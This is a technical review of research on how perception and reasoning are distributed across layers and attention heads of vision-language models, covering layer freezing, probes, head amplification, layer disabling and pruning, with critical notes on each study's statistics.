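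Freezing the middle third caused the largest loss, lowering the vision score to 25. This may be because changes in the surrounding layers disturb visual processing unless the middle layers can adjust to them. The drop could also be due to chance, since each condition had only one training run of only 2,000 steps.

A study of robots gives another reason to doubt that learning requires a particular region. Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, trained models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The main one, π0.5, has an 18-layer language model and a separate 18-layer network that produces the movements. They trained one layer at a time, in either the language model or the movement network. Training any of several single layers in the movement network worked about as well as training every layer in both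 parts. The choice of layer mattered more in the language model. On one task, success rates ranged from 48.67% to 92.89% depending on which language model layer was trained, and from 88.00% to 95.33% for layers of the movement network. Closing a drawer with a robot is very different from solving geometry problems, but the results show that reinforcement learning can produce similar gains by changing different layers.

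As with fact editing, the layers where training improves performance aren't necessarily the ones that perform the task. The last third of the model could do most of the reasoning even when frozen, if training the earlier layers improved the representations they pass to it.

### More attention to the image in later layers

In all three recipes, the tokens of the model's written reasoning attended more to image tokens in the middle and late layers after reinforcement learning, while attention in early layers hardly changed. Li, Li and Zhou also compared the weights before and after training, and found that both supervised training and reinforcement learning changed the middle layers most. A singular value decomposition of the weight changes showed that reinforcement learning concentrated its changes in fewer directions in the middle and late layers.

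Attention at layer 20 can rise even if training did not change that layer, because attention depends on the hidden states a layer receives, and those depend on all the layers before it. When Jia and colleagues trained one layer of the movement network, attention also shifted in later layers, whose weights they had frozen.

The increase in late layers' attention to the image suggests that these layers continue to collect visual information while the model reasons. If they only reasoned over facts that earlier layers had extracted, more attention to the image would be of little use. But attention weights show only where a layer collects information, not how much that information affects the answer.

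### Probing layers 17 and 35

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in both the model's representations and its attention. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 layers, on four simulated tasks: crossing a grid without falling into holes (FrozenLake), pushing boxes onto targets (Sokoban), doing arithmetic with playing cards, and finding objects in a house. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the success rate rose from 15.62% to 78.13% in FrozenLake and from 13.47% to 80.35% in Sokoban.

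The model also got better at simple questions about still images from the environments, such as how many holes a grid contains, with gains of up to about 11 points. Supervised training on expert moves did not produce these gains. To find their source, Zhang and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct answer from the output of the vision encoder and from two layers of the language model, at eleven stages of training. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, so they could also detect information that a linear probe would miss.

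| Where the probe reads | FrozenLake, hole count | Sokoban, box count |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder, throughout training | 65.56–68.89% | 20.71–23.57% |
| Layer 17, before and at best | 80.56%, 93.33% | 47.86%, 63.57% |
| Layer 35, before and later | 80.56%, 85.56% | 46.43%, 60.71% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improved the use of visual information but left perception mostly unchanged. This follows only if perception ends at the encoder. Before reinforcement learning, the probe already predicted the hole count much more accurately from layer 17 than from the encoder's output, so the language model was making the count easier to extract. Training strengthened this effect. Counting holes is perception in the ordinary sense, so by that standard training improved perception inside the language model.

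Layer 17 was chosen because it is about halfway through the language model, and layer 35 because it is the last. Two layers are too few to locate the change. Since hidden states are running sums, the improvement at layer 17 could have arisen at layer 3 or at layer 16. But it had to arise by layer 17, and it was larger there than at layer 35 in both environments. Qwen3-VL-4B showed the same pattern in FrozenLake, with a gain of 6.1 points at layer 17 and 2.8 at layer 35. A better representation in the first half of the language model doesn't fit a simple account in which reinforcement learning improves only late processing.

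The model also often answered wrongly when a probe could read the correct answer from its activations. Before reinforcement learning, the probe at layer 17 found the correct hole count for about 81% of the test images, while the model answered only 28.89% correctly. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the model attended too little to the image. They measured attention per token relative to the average over all tokens, so a value of 1 is average. During training, the value for image tokens rose from 0.3397 to 0.3578, and that for text tokens fell from 2.6979 to 2.6600.

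These shifts are small, so the researchers tested whether changing attention alone could affect accuracy. In the untrained model, they added a constant λ to the attention scores of image tokens before the model converted the scores into weights. This multiplies each image token's weight by e^λ, and the model then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. With λ = 0.5, each image token's weight increases by about 65% relative to each text token's. The table shows accuracy in percent when they applied the constant at different depths.

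| Layers with extra attention to the image | FrozenLake | EzPoints (cards) | Sokoban | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.89 | 82.22 | 25.00 | 78.75 |
| Shallow | 31.67 | 81.67 | 26.43 | 79.00 |
| Deep (second half) | 33.89 | 83.33 | 27.86 | 80.50 |
| All | 33.89 | 82.22 | 26.43 | 80.63 |

More attention to the image helps somewhat, and favouring text tokens in the deep layers instead lowered FrozenLake accuracy to 23.33%. The evidence that depth matters is weaker. The test sets contain 180 images each for FrozenLake and the card game and 140 for Sokoban, so increasing attention to the image in deep rather than shallow layers gave four, three and two more correct answers, respectively. Extra attention in shallow layers also helped in three of the four environments, which would be hard to explain if those layers had already finished processing the image or if only the deep layers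 used it.

### The reward matters as well as the depth

The vision encoder's flat results may be specific to this kind of training. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) found stronger and more localised visual features in the encoder after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Supervised training produced weaker features, but the comparison was not entirely even because only the preference method included examples of bad answers. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that an encoder's features can change while a probe's accuracy stays the same.

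A reward for the correct final answer may teach perception poorly, because a model can read a diagram correctly and still lose the reward through an arithmetic mistake, or misread it and guess right. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) found that such rewards track reasoning more closely than perception, and that adding a reward for perception improved results on questions that depend heavily on the image. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) obtained higher perception scores from reinforcement learning aimed at perception than from supervised training on captions, in both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Which layers change most under one reward may therefore depend as much on what that reward trains as on where the model perceives and reasons. Repeating the freezing experiment with a perception reward would separate these explanations.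 If the early third then became necessary, its small role in the original experiment would be due to the reward.

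## Moving the boundary layers

Li, Li and Zhou divided their model into equal thirds for convenience and kept the boundaries fixed. Lu and colleagues instead moved the boundaries through the layers of one model, measured its accuracy at each position, and concluded that the boundaries behave like "task-dependent bands". They first published the work in October 2025 and later revised it for CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference.

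They aimed to reduce hallucinations (answers that the image does not support) in models that write out long reasoning before answering. They attribute one kind of error, perceptual bias, to early layers and another, reasoning drift, to later layers. In an example of perceptual bias, a model misread a blue Texas on an election map as red and answered that the Republicans had won there. In an example of reasoning drift, the image showed a speech addressed to Brezhnev, and the question was whether it was addressed to Gorbachev. The model's reasoning mentioned Brezhnev by name several times, but it still answered yes.

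### Two boundaries and a label for each head

The method strengthens some attention heads and leaves the rest alone. To choose them, it calculates each head's image share, the fraction of its attention that goes to image tokens:

S = average over attending tokens i of [sum over image tokens j of a(i, j)]

Here a(i, j) is the attention weight from token i to token j, so a share of 0.30 means 30% of the head's attention goes to the image.

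A head's label then depends on its layer and its image share. A perception head lies at or before the last perception layer (the perception limit) and has an image share above a threshold. A reasoning head lies at or after the first reasoning layer (the reasoning start) and has an image share below a second, much lower threshold. All other heads stay unlabelled.

A layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs O, and the method multiplies each one by a gain γ:

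output = γ₁O₁ + γ₂O₂ + …

Lu and colleagues worked out their settings mainly on Ocean-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with additional reinforcement learning. They set the perception limit to layer 7, the reasoning start to layer 3, and the thresholds to 0.22 and 0.01. The gain is 1.16 for perception heads, 1.30 for reasoning heads and 1 for unlabelled heads. The table shows the result of applying these settings to three invented heads in layer 5, and then of swapping the two boundaries.

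| Image share | Label with limit 7 and start 3 | Gain | Label with limit 3 and start 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Perception | 1.16 | None |
| 0.10 | None | 1 | None |
| 0.005 | Reasoning | 1.30 | None |

Only the swapped boundaries satisfy the paper's formula, in which the perception limit cannot come after the reasoning start. With those boundaries, layer 5 would fall in a transition zone, and the method would not change any of that layer's heads. With the settings Lu and colleagues chose, layers 3 to 7 belong to both groups. Their settings for R1-Onevision, another model trained from Qwen2.5-VL, have the same overlap, and those for Kimi-VL, from a different model family, overlap from layer 5 to layer 10. None of these three settings satisfies the formula. The phrase "clear functional boundaries" in the paper's introduction fits neither these settings nor the paper's conclusion about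 bands.

The boundaries also affect a head's label independently of what the head does. A head in layer 12 with an image share of 0.30 attends to the image as much as the perception head in layer 5, but it gets no label because layer 12 is beyond the perception limit. A head's label can also change while the model generates text, because the method keeps recalculating image shares.

Across the three models and five benchmarks, accuracy rose by 4.2 points on average, with less than 1% additional computation. Some part of the procedure evidently works, but it is unclear whether it works because the labels are right.

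### The sweep on Ocean-R1

For the sweep, Lu and colleagues kept the thresholds and gains fixed and tried more than 150 combinations of perception limit and reasoning start. The best and worst combinations differed by 27.4%.

On SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about ordinary images and videos, the best results came with a perception limit around layers 5 to 9 and a reasoning start around layers 2 to 5. On MathVision, a collection of competition problems with diagrams, the best results came with a reasoning start near layer 10. Accuracy was low with boundaries around layers 10 to 17. It was high again with a reasoning start near layer 24, though results there varied by about 5% depending on the perception limit and the task.

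Good results came from ranges of boundary settings, and the ranges differed between tasks. If one layer separated perception from reasoning, the same boundary should have worked best for every task. Lu and colleagues therefore propose a gradual transition in which some layers have mixed roles.

However, their account of the transition zone is hard to test. They suggest that the high MathVision scores near layer 10 mark a transition from perception to reasoning, but they also read the low scores between layers 10 and 17 as a sign of a transition zone, where the two functions intertwine. If both high and low accuracy count as evidence for a transition zone, it is unclear what result would count against one.

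A more basic difficulty is that with a reasoning start of 10, the method strengthens reasoning heads in layer 10 and every later layer, not just layer 10. With a start of 24, it strengthens them only in the last four layers, so most of the model's reasoning heads keep their normal strength. Good results there could mean that late heads matter for reasoning, or that amplifying the earlier heads hurts performance.

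Lu and colleagues give a formula that makes the problem easier to see. If u is how far a head's output points in a direction that helps with the task, the total benefit of amplification is roughly:

benefit ≈ (γ₁ − 1)u₁ + (γ₂ − 1)u₂ + …

Moving the reasoning start one layer later removes only one layer's reasoning heads from this sum. In the invented example below, the second row gives the accuracy gained by amplifying the reasoning heads in each group of layers. The third row gives the total gain when the reasoning start is the first layer of that group.

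| Layers | 3–9 | 10–16 | 17–23 | 24–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained from this group | +5 | 0 | −4 | +3 |
| Total from this group onwards | +4 | −1 | −1 | +3 |

The totals are high for a start at layer 3, low at 10 and 17, and high again at 24, much like in the sweep. But amplifying layers 10 to 16 makes no difference. The low scores come from layers 17 to 23, and the largest benefit comes from layers 3 to 9. A dip in the sweep between layers 10 and 17 therefore doesn't show that anything unusual happens in those layers.

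The difference between SEED-Bench and MathVision is more informative. If MathVision really does better when the range starts at layer 10 instead of layer 3, strengthening the reasoning heads in layers 3 to 9 must lower its score on balance, while SEED-Bench tolerates or benefits from the same change. This would agree with other researchers' finding that the effects of removing layers differ by task.

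But amplification only tests whether a head's influence is too weak, which doesn't establish what the head does. A head that is essential for reading a diagram may already have the right strength, so multiplying its output by 1.30 would do nothing or cause harm. Amplifying a head with a minor role could still produce a gain if the model normally underuses it. The sweep can therefore show that the best place to intervene depends on the task, but the places where perception and reasoning happen might not move in the same way.

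The precise positions are not very reliable either. The small version of MathVision used in the main evaluation has 304 questions, so a three-point difference is about nine answers. The best score among more than 150 settings will also be partly due to chance. Lu and colleagues chose their final boundaries using results on benchmarks that they also used to report the method's gains, which probably inflates the gains for Ocean-R1 somewhat.

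### Which heads helped on which tests

In a separate experiment that tests the labels more directly, Lu and colleagues amplified only the perception heads, only the reasoning heads, or both. The table shows percent accuracy on MathVision and HallusionBench, a set of 1,129 questions about charts, maps, optical illusions and other images that tend to mislead models.

| Model and benchmark | Unaltered | Perception heads | Reasoning heads | Both |
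|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-R1, HallusionBench | 49.4 | 48.2 | 54.4 | 53.6 |
| Ocean-R1, MathVision | 20.1 | 26.0 | 24.4 | 25.7 |
| R1-Onevision, HallusionBench | 58.3 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 60.8 |
| R1-Onevision, MathVision | 33.5 | 33.9 | 29.6 | 39.1 |
| Kimi-VL, HallusionBench | 64.8 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 68.2 |
| Kimi-VL, MathVision | 56.2 | 58.5 | 62.8 | 60.5 |

If the labels were right, perception heads should help more on HallusionBench and reasoning heads more on MathVision. Kimi-VL fits that pattern, although the difference on HallusionBench is only half a point. Ocean-R1, the model used for the sweep, shows the opposite. Its reasoning heads raised the HallusionBench score by 5 points, while its perception heads lowered it slightly. On MathVision, its perception heads helped a little more than its reasoning heads.

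Some errors on HallusionBench come from language rather than perception, like the mistaken answer about Gorbachev, and stronger reasoning heads might well prevent them. The MMStar results are harder to explain this way, because the benchmark's designers selected questions that cannot be answered without the image. On MMStar, amplifying Ocean-R1's perception heads lowered accuracy from 45.2% to 43.7%, and amplifying its reasoning heads raised it to 50.5%. Ocean-R1's so-called reasoning heads seem to help with visual questions, or at least amplifying them does.

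R1-Onevision has the same base model and the same two boundaries as Ocean-R1, yet amplifying its reasoning heads lowered its MathVision score by 3.9 points instead of raising it. Amplifying its perception heads raised the score by 0.4 points, and amplifying both groups raised it by 5.6, although the separate effects sum to a loss of 3.5. The effects evidently aren't additive, so the formula for the total benefit is only a rough guide, as are any conclusions about single layers drawn from the sweep. Lu and colleagues take the result as evidence that hallucination arises from the interaction of perception and reasoning, which is plausible but is also a reason not to assign one function to each group.

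None of these comparisons includes randomly chosen heads. If multiplying the outputs of an equal number of random heads in the same layers also raised Ocean-R1's score, the gains would provide little evidence about perception or reasoning.

### The study behind the labels

The idea that visual attention belongs to early layers draws on a study by Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024), *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*. They examined nine LLaVA-type models, using 5,700 samples from a dataset of counting questions with single-digit answers. They recorded how much of each head's attention went to the image when the model produced the digit.

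Image attention was high in the first layers, fell, rose again at intermediate depth and then tapered off, although a few heads attended strongly to the image again at the output layer. A simple sequence of early perception and later reasoning would not predict the second peak. The pattern did not carry over to MMBench and POPE, benchmarks with more straightforward questions, where the distinctive activity was mostly in the first few layers. Bi and colleagues suggest that the counting questions require the model to attend to the image twice, first to find the object and then to count others like it.

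Because attention weight alone was inconsistent, they added a concentration score:

C = 1 − H / log₂(N)

H is the entropy of the head's attention, which is low when attention falls on a few tokens, and N is the number of tokens. C is close to 1 for a head that focuses on a small area and close to 0 for one that spreads its attention evenly. Each head's rank depends on its image share multiplied by 1 + C·f(ℓ), where f(ℓ) decreases with depth. This favours early layers, so a concentration of highly ranked heads there is partly a product of the formula.

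The removal experiment is better evidence. Bi and colleagues divided each model into thirds and disabled 20 heads at a time, either the highest-ranked heads in one third or random ones. The table shows how many points of accuracy LLaVA-1.5-7B lost.

| Heads disabled | MMBench | POPE | Q-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early third, highest-ranked | 24.4 | 28.2 | 20.9 |
| Early third, random | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
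| Middle third, highest-ranked | 11.9 | 15.3 | 10.4 |
| Middle third, random | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Late third, highest-ranked | 6.6 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Late third, random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

(The labels may be unreliable, since two of the study's tables attach the same baseline scores on MMBench and POPE to different LLaVA versions.)

Highly ranked heads mattered most in the early third of the layers. They also mattered more than random heads in the middle and late thirds, so the results show that visual processing declines with depth but does not end. As with whole layers, the early figures may also include damage that has little to do with vision. In a related test, disabling 100 lower-ranked early heads lowered this model's MMBench score by 64 points, slightly more than disabling the 30 highest-ranked ones did.

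Bi and colleagues looked for visual heads rather than reasoning heads, so their study offers no evidence that a head that barely attends to the image is reasoning. They mention that researchers have found heads in text models with other functions, such as attending to the previous token, to rare words or to grammatical structure. Any of these heads could have an image share below 0.01, and a method that classified heads by image share would label them as reasoning heads if they lay past the reasoning start.

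### From LLaVA to Ocean-R1

The location of visual heads differs greatly between model families. Bi and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between related models but below 0.1 between models from different families. Ocean-R1 and R1-Onevision belong to the Qwen family, and none of the nine models in that study did.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, measured how much Qwen2-VL-7B attended to photographs while describing them. When the model named an object, its attention to the image was low in early layers and highest at around layers 15 to 28, the second half of its layers. LLaVA-1.5-7B attended strongly to the image in its first one or two layers, but its longest run of high-attention layers was at around layers 20 to 27 of 32. If Ocean-R1 resembles Qwen2-VL, a perception limit of layer 7 excludes the layers where Ocean-R1 attends to the image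 most.

Training for reasoning may change the pattern again. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) reports that models without such training kept relatively high attention to the image from shallow to intermediate layers, whereas the reasoning models' attention to it was weaker and more scattered. A threshold that suits a non-reasoning model could therefore miss many visual heads in a reasoning model.

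With a fixed threshold, a head can also lose its perception label just because the answer is long. In the counting dataset, the average input had about 650 tokens, 576 of them from the image. A head that spread its attention evenly over such an input would have an image share of 576/650, or 89%. After the model had written 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the same even spread would give the image 576/2,650, or 22%, just below the threshold for a perception head.

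### High attention and actual use

Even where image share is stable, it may not indicate which heads a model uses. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. They first blocked the flow of image information through one head at a time. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's score in 80% of cases, probably because other heads could make up for it. So they blocked many different groups of heads and fitted a linear formula to the results:

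predicted score = b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

For each head, x is 1 if the head is intact and 0 if it is blocked, and the fitted coefficient θ estimates the head's contribution. In every model, the formula explained more than 77% of the variation on average. The contributions did not necessarily correlate with image attention, and restoring the model's answer took fewer heads when they were chosen by contribution than by attention.

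The most important heads for naming an object were in the middle-to-late layers. Naming an object is perception by every definition used here, so this result fits poorly with the finding that perception heads are in layers 0 to 7. Both findings can be true if early layers refine the image tokens and later heads carry the result to the answer. But then the layer where perception ends depends on whether one counts the refining or the carrying as perception.

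Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested how much the choice of visual heads depends on how attention is measured. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they ranked heads by their attention to the image region a question referred to, and took the top 100. When they repeated the ranking with the other half of the same data, 96 to 99 heads stayed on the list. When they read attention from different tokens, such as the last token of the prompt instead of the words of the question, a median of 49 stayed. When they changed the type of question, 55 stayed, and when they changed the images, 84 did.

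They then intervened on the selected heads in two ways. First, they stopped the heads from attending to the image, to test whether the model needed them. For heads selected using attention from the words of a request such as "Find the truck", this masking lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12 more on a picture of the target than on an unrelated picture. For random heads in the same layers, the difference was almost zero. Heads selected using attention from the last prompt token did not differ reliably from random ones.

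Kadir and Sonntag tested whether the heads could steer the answer by forcing the heads' attention towards the region with the right answer or towards a wrong one. None of the 12 sets of heads they tried steered the model better than random heads from the same layers. This result doesn't refute Lu and colleagues, because they amplified the heads' output rather than redirecting their attention. But it does show why their gains need to be compared with gains from random heads before anyone attributes them to the labels.

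High attention to the image can also be unfocused. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) measured the image share and entropy of attention heads in five models on 1,500 questions about text in images. Heads that attended more to the image also tended to have higher entropy, meaning they spread their attention more widely over it. A threshold on image share alone would select many of these unfocused heads, so the paper counts a head as visual only if it has both a high image share and low entropy.

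Focus doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.001 between one measure of attention structure and correctness over 3,090 answers from three model families. Attention was still necessary, since masking the top 30% of image patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points. Wang and colleagues found that a model attended to the image as much when naming objects it had invented as when naming real ones. In one example, a model describing a kitchen attended to a vent as it wrote "microwave", though the picture contained no microwave.

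Lu and colleagues have a more direct measure of their own, which they use only to illustrate individual cases. They place an adjustable multiplier g on each head's output and calculate how the model's loss L, its error on the next word, would respond to a small change:

influence = ∂L/∂g

A negative value means that strengthening the head would make the intended word more likely. This value measures a head's effect rather than where it attends, but calculating it requires knowing which word the model should produce. Image share can be calculated without knowing that word, so it is practical for improving answers when the model is in use, but it is less suitable as evidence of what a head does.

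### Labelling heads by what they contain

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, used probes instead of image share. They broke 1,409 complex questions into 5,744 smaller ones and assigned each smaller question to one of eight functions, such as recognising colours and shapes, mathematical reasoning, or inferring something that isn't stated. For each head and function, they trained a probe to predict from the head's output whether the model was answering a question of that kind.

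In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model of Ocean-R1, fewer than 7% of attention heads gave a probe accuracy above 90% for any function. Heads associated with inference were more common in higher layers, while those associated with mathematics were spread throughout the network. A single head could serve several functions.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the heads mattered by suppressing the top 10% for each function and comparing the result with suppressing the same number of random heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, performance on mathematical questions was 65.9% with random heads suppressed and zero with the selected heads suppressed. In the 7B model, performance on simple visual features was 83.2% with random heads suppressed and 30.0% with the selected heads suppressed. The fall to zero might mean that the model could no longer write any usable answer. But suppressing heads selected for the function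 being tested did more damage than suppressing heads selected for another function.

The probe scores are harder to interpret for questions of depth because each probe received the average output of all heads in the layer as well as the output of its own head, so a high score may partly reflect the layer. The probes also learned to recognise the type of question, which a head could represent without performing the task that the question requires. Even so, the dispersed mathematics heads are a problem for any method based on two boundaries. Starting the reasoning layers late enough to exclude most visual processing would also exclude some of the heads that the model needs for mathematics, while starting them early would include layers that recognise colours and shapes.

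## Removing single layers across many tasks

Lu and colleagues strengthened selected attention heads and compared a few benchmarks. In *Do All Individual Layers Help?*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) disabled one layer's attention at a time and recorded the effect on nearly 100 tasks. Disabling attention in some layers improved some answers, and tasks that seem to need similar abilities tended to respond similarly. If early layers perceived and late layers reasoned, the perceptual tasks should respond as a distinct group.

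### One layer's attention at a time

Liu and colleagues set the weights of a layer's attention component to zero and leave its MLP alone. The rule for the hidden state then becomes:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ)

This removes less than layer skipping, which would also drop m(ℓ).

Disabling MLPs did far more damage. Disabling the MLP in an early layer or the last layer sharply reduced accuracy on all six tasks, by up to 47.6 points on coarse perception and 25.6 on mathematics. For most middle layers, disabling the MLP did little harm and brought no notable gains. As in the text models that Nepal and colleagues tested, a large loss at an early layer is not specific to perception.

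The models were LLaVA-NeXT-8B, Qwen2-VL-2B and two sizes of InternVL2. The tasks are categories from six benchmarks, and they range from recognising celebrities to solving algebra problems. For each task, Liu and colleagues record the change in accuracy at every layer:

v(ℓ) = accuracy without layer ℓ's attention − normal accuracy

The resulting profile has 32 numbers for LLaVA. A positive number means the model did better without that layer's attention, and Liu and colleagues call such a layer task-interfering.

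On MMMU, disabling the attention of some single layer raised accuracy by more than 5% on 54.1% of tasks in LLaVA and 75.6% in Qwen2-VL. Some of this apparent interference is probably chance, because the percentages count the best result from many layers and MMMU's validation set has only 30 questions per subject. Suppose that disabling a layer switches two answers between right and wrong, each in a random direction. A quarter of the time, both become right and the score rises by 6.7 points. If LLaVA's 32 layers behaved independently, nearly every subject would have at least one such gain. Real layers are not independent, since the same borderline answers tend to change, so chance gains should be less common than in this example.

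Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the uniform value 1/N, which Chen and colleagues had used in their weight-exchange study. The resulting accuracies correlated strongly with those from zeroing, but Liu and colleagues compared the accuracies themselves rather than the changes in accuracy. Easy tasks score higher than hard ones under both methods, so some correlation would appear even if the two methods identified different layers as important.

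### Choosing a layer from ten to twenty questions

Testing the chosen layer on new questions gives better evidence, and Liu and colleagues do this with a method called TaLo. It disables each layer's attention in turn on 10, 15 or 20 sample questions from a task and selects the layer whose removal raises accuracy most. It then keeps that layer's attention off for the remaining questions. The table shows the change in accuracy on those remaining questions, in points.

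| Model and task | 10 samples | 15 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, instance reasoning | +4.2 | +4.3 | +4.3 |
| LLaVA, mathematics (MMStar) | +2.5 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| LLaVA, geography of the Americas | +20.0 | +5.0 | +20.0 |
| LLaVA, technology and engineering | +1.1 | +8.3 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2-VL, maps | +2.4 | +16.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, force and motion | +5.9 | −5.9 | +17.6 |
| Qwen2-VL, health and medicine | −1.6 | −2.9 | −5.9 |
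| LLaVA, average of ten main tasks | +3.9 | +5.4 | +2.7 |
| Qwen2-VL, average of ten main tasks | +1.7 | +1.4 | −0.3 |

The abstract highlights the gain of 16.6 points on maps, which appears only with 15 samples. The largest gain was on the geography of the Americas, where LLaVA rose from 10% to 30%. Scores on that task change in steps of 5 points, which implies that the test had 20 questions and LLaVA answered four more correctly. Scores on force and motion change in steps of 5.9 points, which implies about 17 questions, so the best and worst results on that task differ by four answers.

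The gains on instance reasoning and MMStar mathematics are more credible. The scores are consistent with a test of about 240 questions, where a gain of 4.2 points means ten more correct answers. But the tests at the three sample sizes share most of their questions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Liu and colleagues also chose to report tasks on which the models did poorly, and say some other tasks have no interfering layer. The averages therefore don't estimate the effect on a typical task. Choosing a layer from ten questions is also difficult, because scores come in steps of ten points and layers often tie. TaLo adds a few questions to break a tie and, if that fails, takes the latest of the tied layers. When Liu and colleagues redrew the samples 50 times for two tasks, the choices still concentrated on a few layers.

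The selected layers do not follow a simple order from perception to reasoning. According to the supplement to *Do All Individual Layers Help?*, TaLo selected layer 1 of LLaVA to disable for both coarse perception and logical reasoning, layer 15 for fine-grained perception, and layer 6 for mathematics. On new questions, disabling layer 1 lowered coarse perception scores by 2.9 points and logical reasoning scores by 3.8, so it was probably the wrong choice for both tasks.

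### Seven groups of tasks

Liu and colleagues define the distance between two tasks as 1 − ρ, where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the tasks' profiles. Clustering the tasks by this distance produced seven groups.

| Group, as Liu and colleagues name it | Typical members | Members that fit the name less well |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry | Figure questions, cities |
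| Analytical reasoning | Biology, engineering, visual reasoning | Image emotion, maps |
| Scientific knowledge | Chemistry, physics, astronomy | Literature, art and design |
| Integrative reasoning | Logical reasoning, accounting, history | Design, pharmacy |
| Perceptual categorisation | Object localisation, reading text, recognising celebrities | Force and motion, states of matter |
| Predictive reasoning | Future prediction, identity reasoning | Spatial relationships, music |
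| Relational understanding | Social and physical relations | State capitals, plate tectonics |

Most perceptual tasks fall into the same group, separate from the main group of mathematical tasks and from most tasks that depend on knowledge. But spatial relationships and understanding written text, which many researchers would call perception, fall into the predictive group. Mathematical tasks are also split across groups. Two tasks named simply "math" are in the analytical and predictive groups rather than the quantitative one.

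The quantitative tasks may group together partly because most of them are categories from MathVista, which labels each question with both a problem type and the kinds of reasoning it needs. One geometry problem can therefore count towards geometry problem solving, geometry reasoning and algebraic reasoning. Tasks that share questions will have similar profiles whatever the model does internally. MathVista is the only one of the six benchmarks that Liu and colleagues do not class as multiple choice, so the answer format could also make these tasks' profiles similar.

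Figure questions are hard to classify as perception or reasoning because a model may have to read two bars in a chart and then subtract their values. They group with algebra and statistics, which suggests that the calculation, or the shared MathVista questions, shapes their profile more than reading the chart does. Force and motion is a physics topic that falls in the perceptual group, possibly because a question about which way someone is pushing a box depends mostly on recognising the scene. If its profile also rests on fewer than twenty questions, the task could have joined that group by chance.

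Correlation also discards information that matters here. In this invented example, the numbers are changes in accuracy after disabling each of three layers.

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | +6 | +2 | +4 |
| Naming colours | −1 | −5 | −3 |

The second row is the first minus 7, so the correlation between them is exactly 1 and the distance is zero. The two tasks would fall in the same group even though every layer's attention hinders one and helps the other.

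The project page for *Do All Individual Layers Help?* gives two measures of how reliable the task groupings are. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, averaged 0.72 with a spread of 0.24. The silhouette score, which is higher when groups are compact and well separated, was 0.61 and fell to 0.32 after the researchers shuffled the task labels. The profiles evidently contain some real structure, but the wide spread in the Rand index makes it uncertain which group an individual task belongs to. Liu and colleagues also found that the same task can have very different profiles in different models.

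Units smaller than a layer may separate abilities more cleanly. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled selected neurons in six text-only models and compared 46 tasks. Disabling neurons important for one language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The study did not test vision, but like the merging results of Huang and colleagues, it suggests that whole layers are too coarse a unit for separating abilities.

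### Ranking layers by how much they change the input

A layer that hardly changes its input for mathematics may be expendable for mathematics. Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026), in *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection*, used this idea to prune models, which means deleting layers permanently to make the models smaller. For each layer, they calculated the cosine similarity between every token's hidden state before and after it:

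similarity = (h(ℓ−1) · h(ℓ)) / (‖h(ℓ−1)‖ ‖h(ℓ)‖)

A value near 1 means the layer barely changed the state's direction. The researchers averaged the values separately over 5,000 mathematical inputs and 4,000 others, such as requests to caption an image or count objects.

In Qwen3-VL-2B and 4B, mathematical inputs changed most in the middle-to-late layers, and other inputs in the early-to-middle layers. This resembles the expected order of perception before reasoning. But the measurement covers only a picture and an instruction, not the solution the model would then write. Some of the mathematical instructions were only to rephrase a problem or turn it into equations. A large change also need not be important, since a small one can decide the answer.

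Khaki and colleagues then deleted 10% of the layers, keeping the first and last, and briefly fine-tuned every model to restore stability. The table compares accuracy on NuminaMath, a set of competition problems rendered as images, and VStar, which tests perception of fine detail.

| Layers deleted | 2B, NuminaMath | 2B, VStar | 4B, NuminaMath | 4B, VStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, same fine-tuning | 52.6 | 78.0 | 64.1 | 82.2 |
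| Least change on mathematics | 44.2 | 74.3 | 52.4 | 81.2 |
| Least change on other inputs | 40.0 | 77.0 | 55.5 | 81.2 |
| Mostly early layers, chosen by similarity to neighbours | 30.5 | 62.8 | 62.4 | 82.7 |
| Random | 31.9 | 64.4 | 56.8 | 78.0 |

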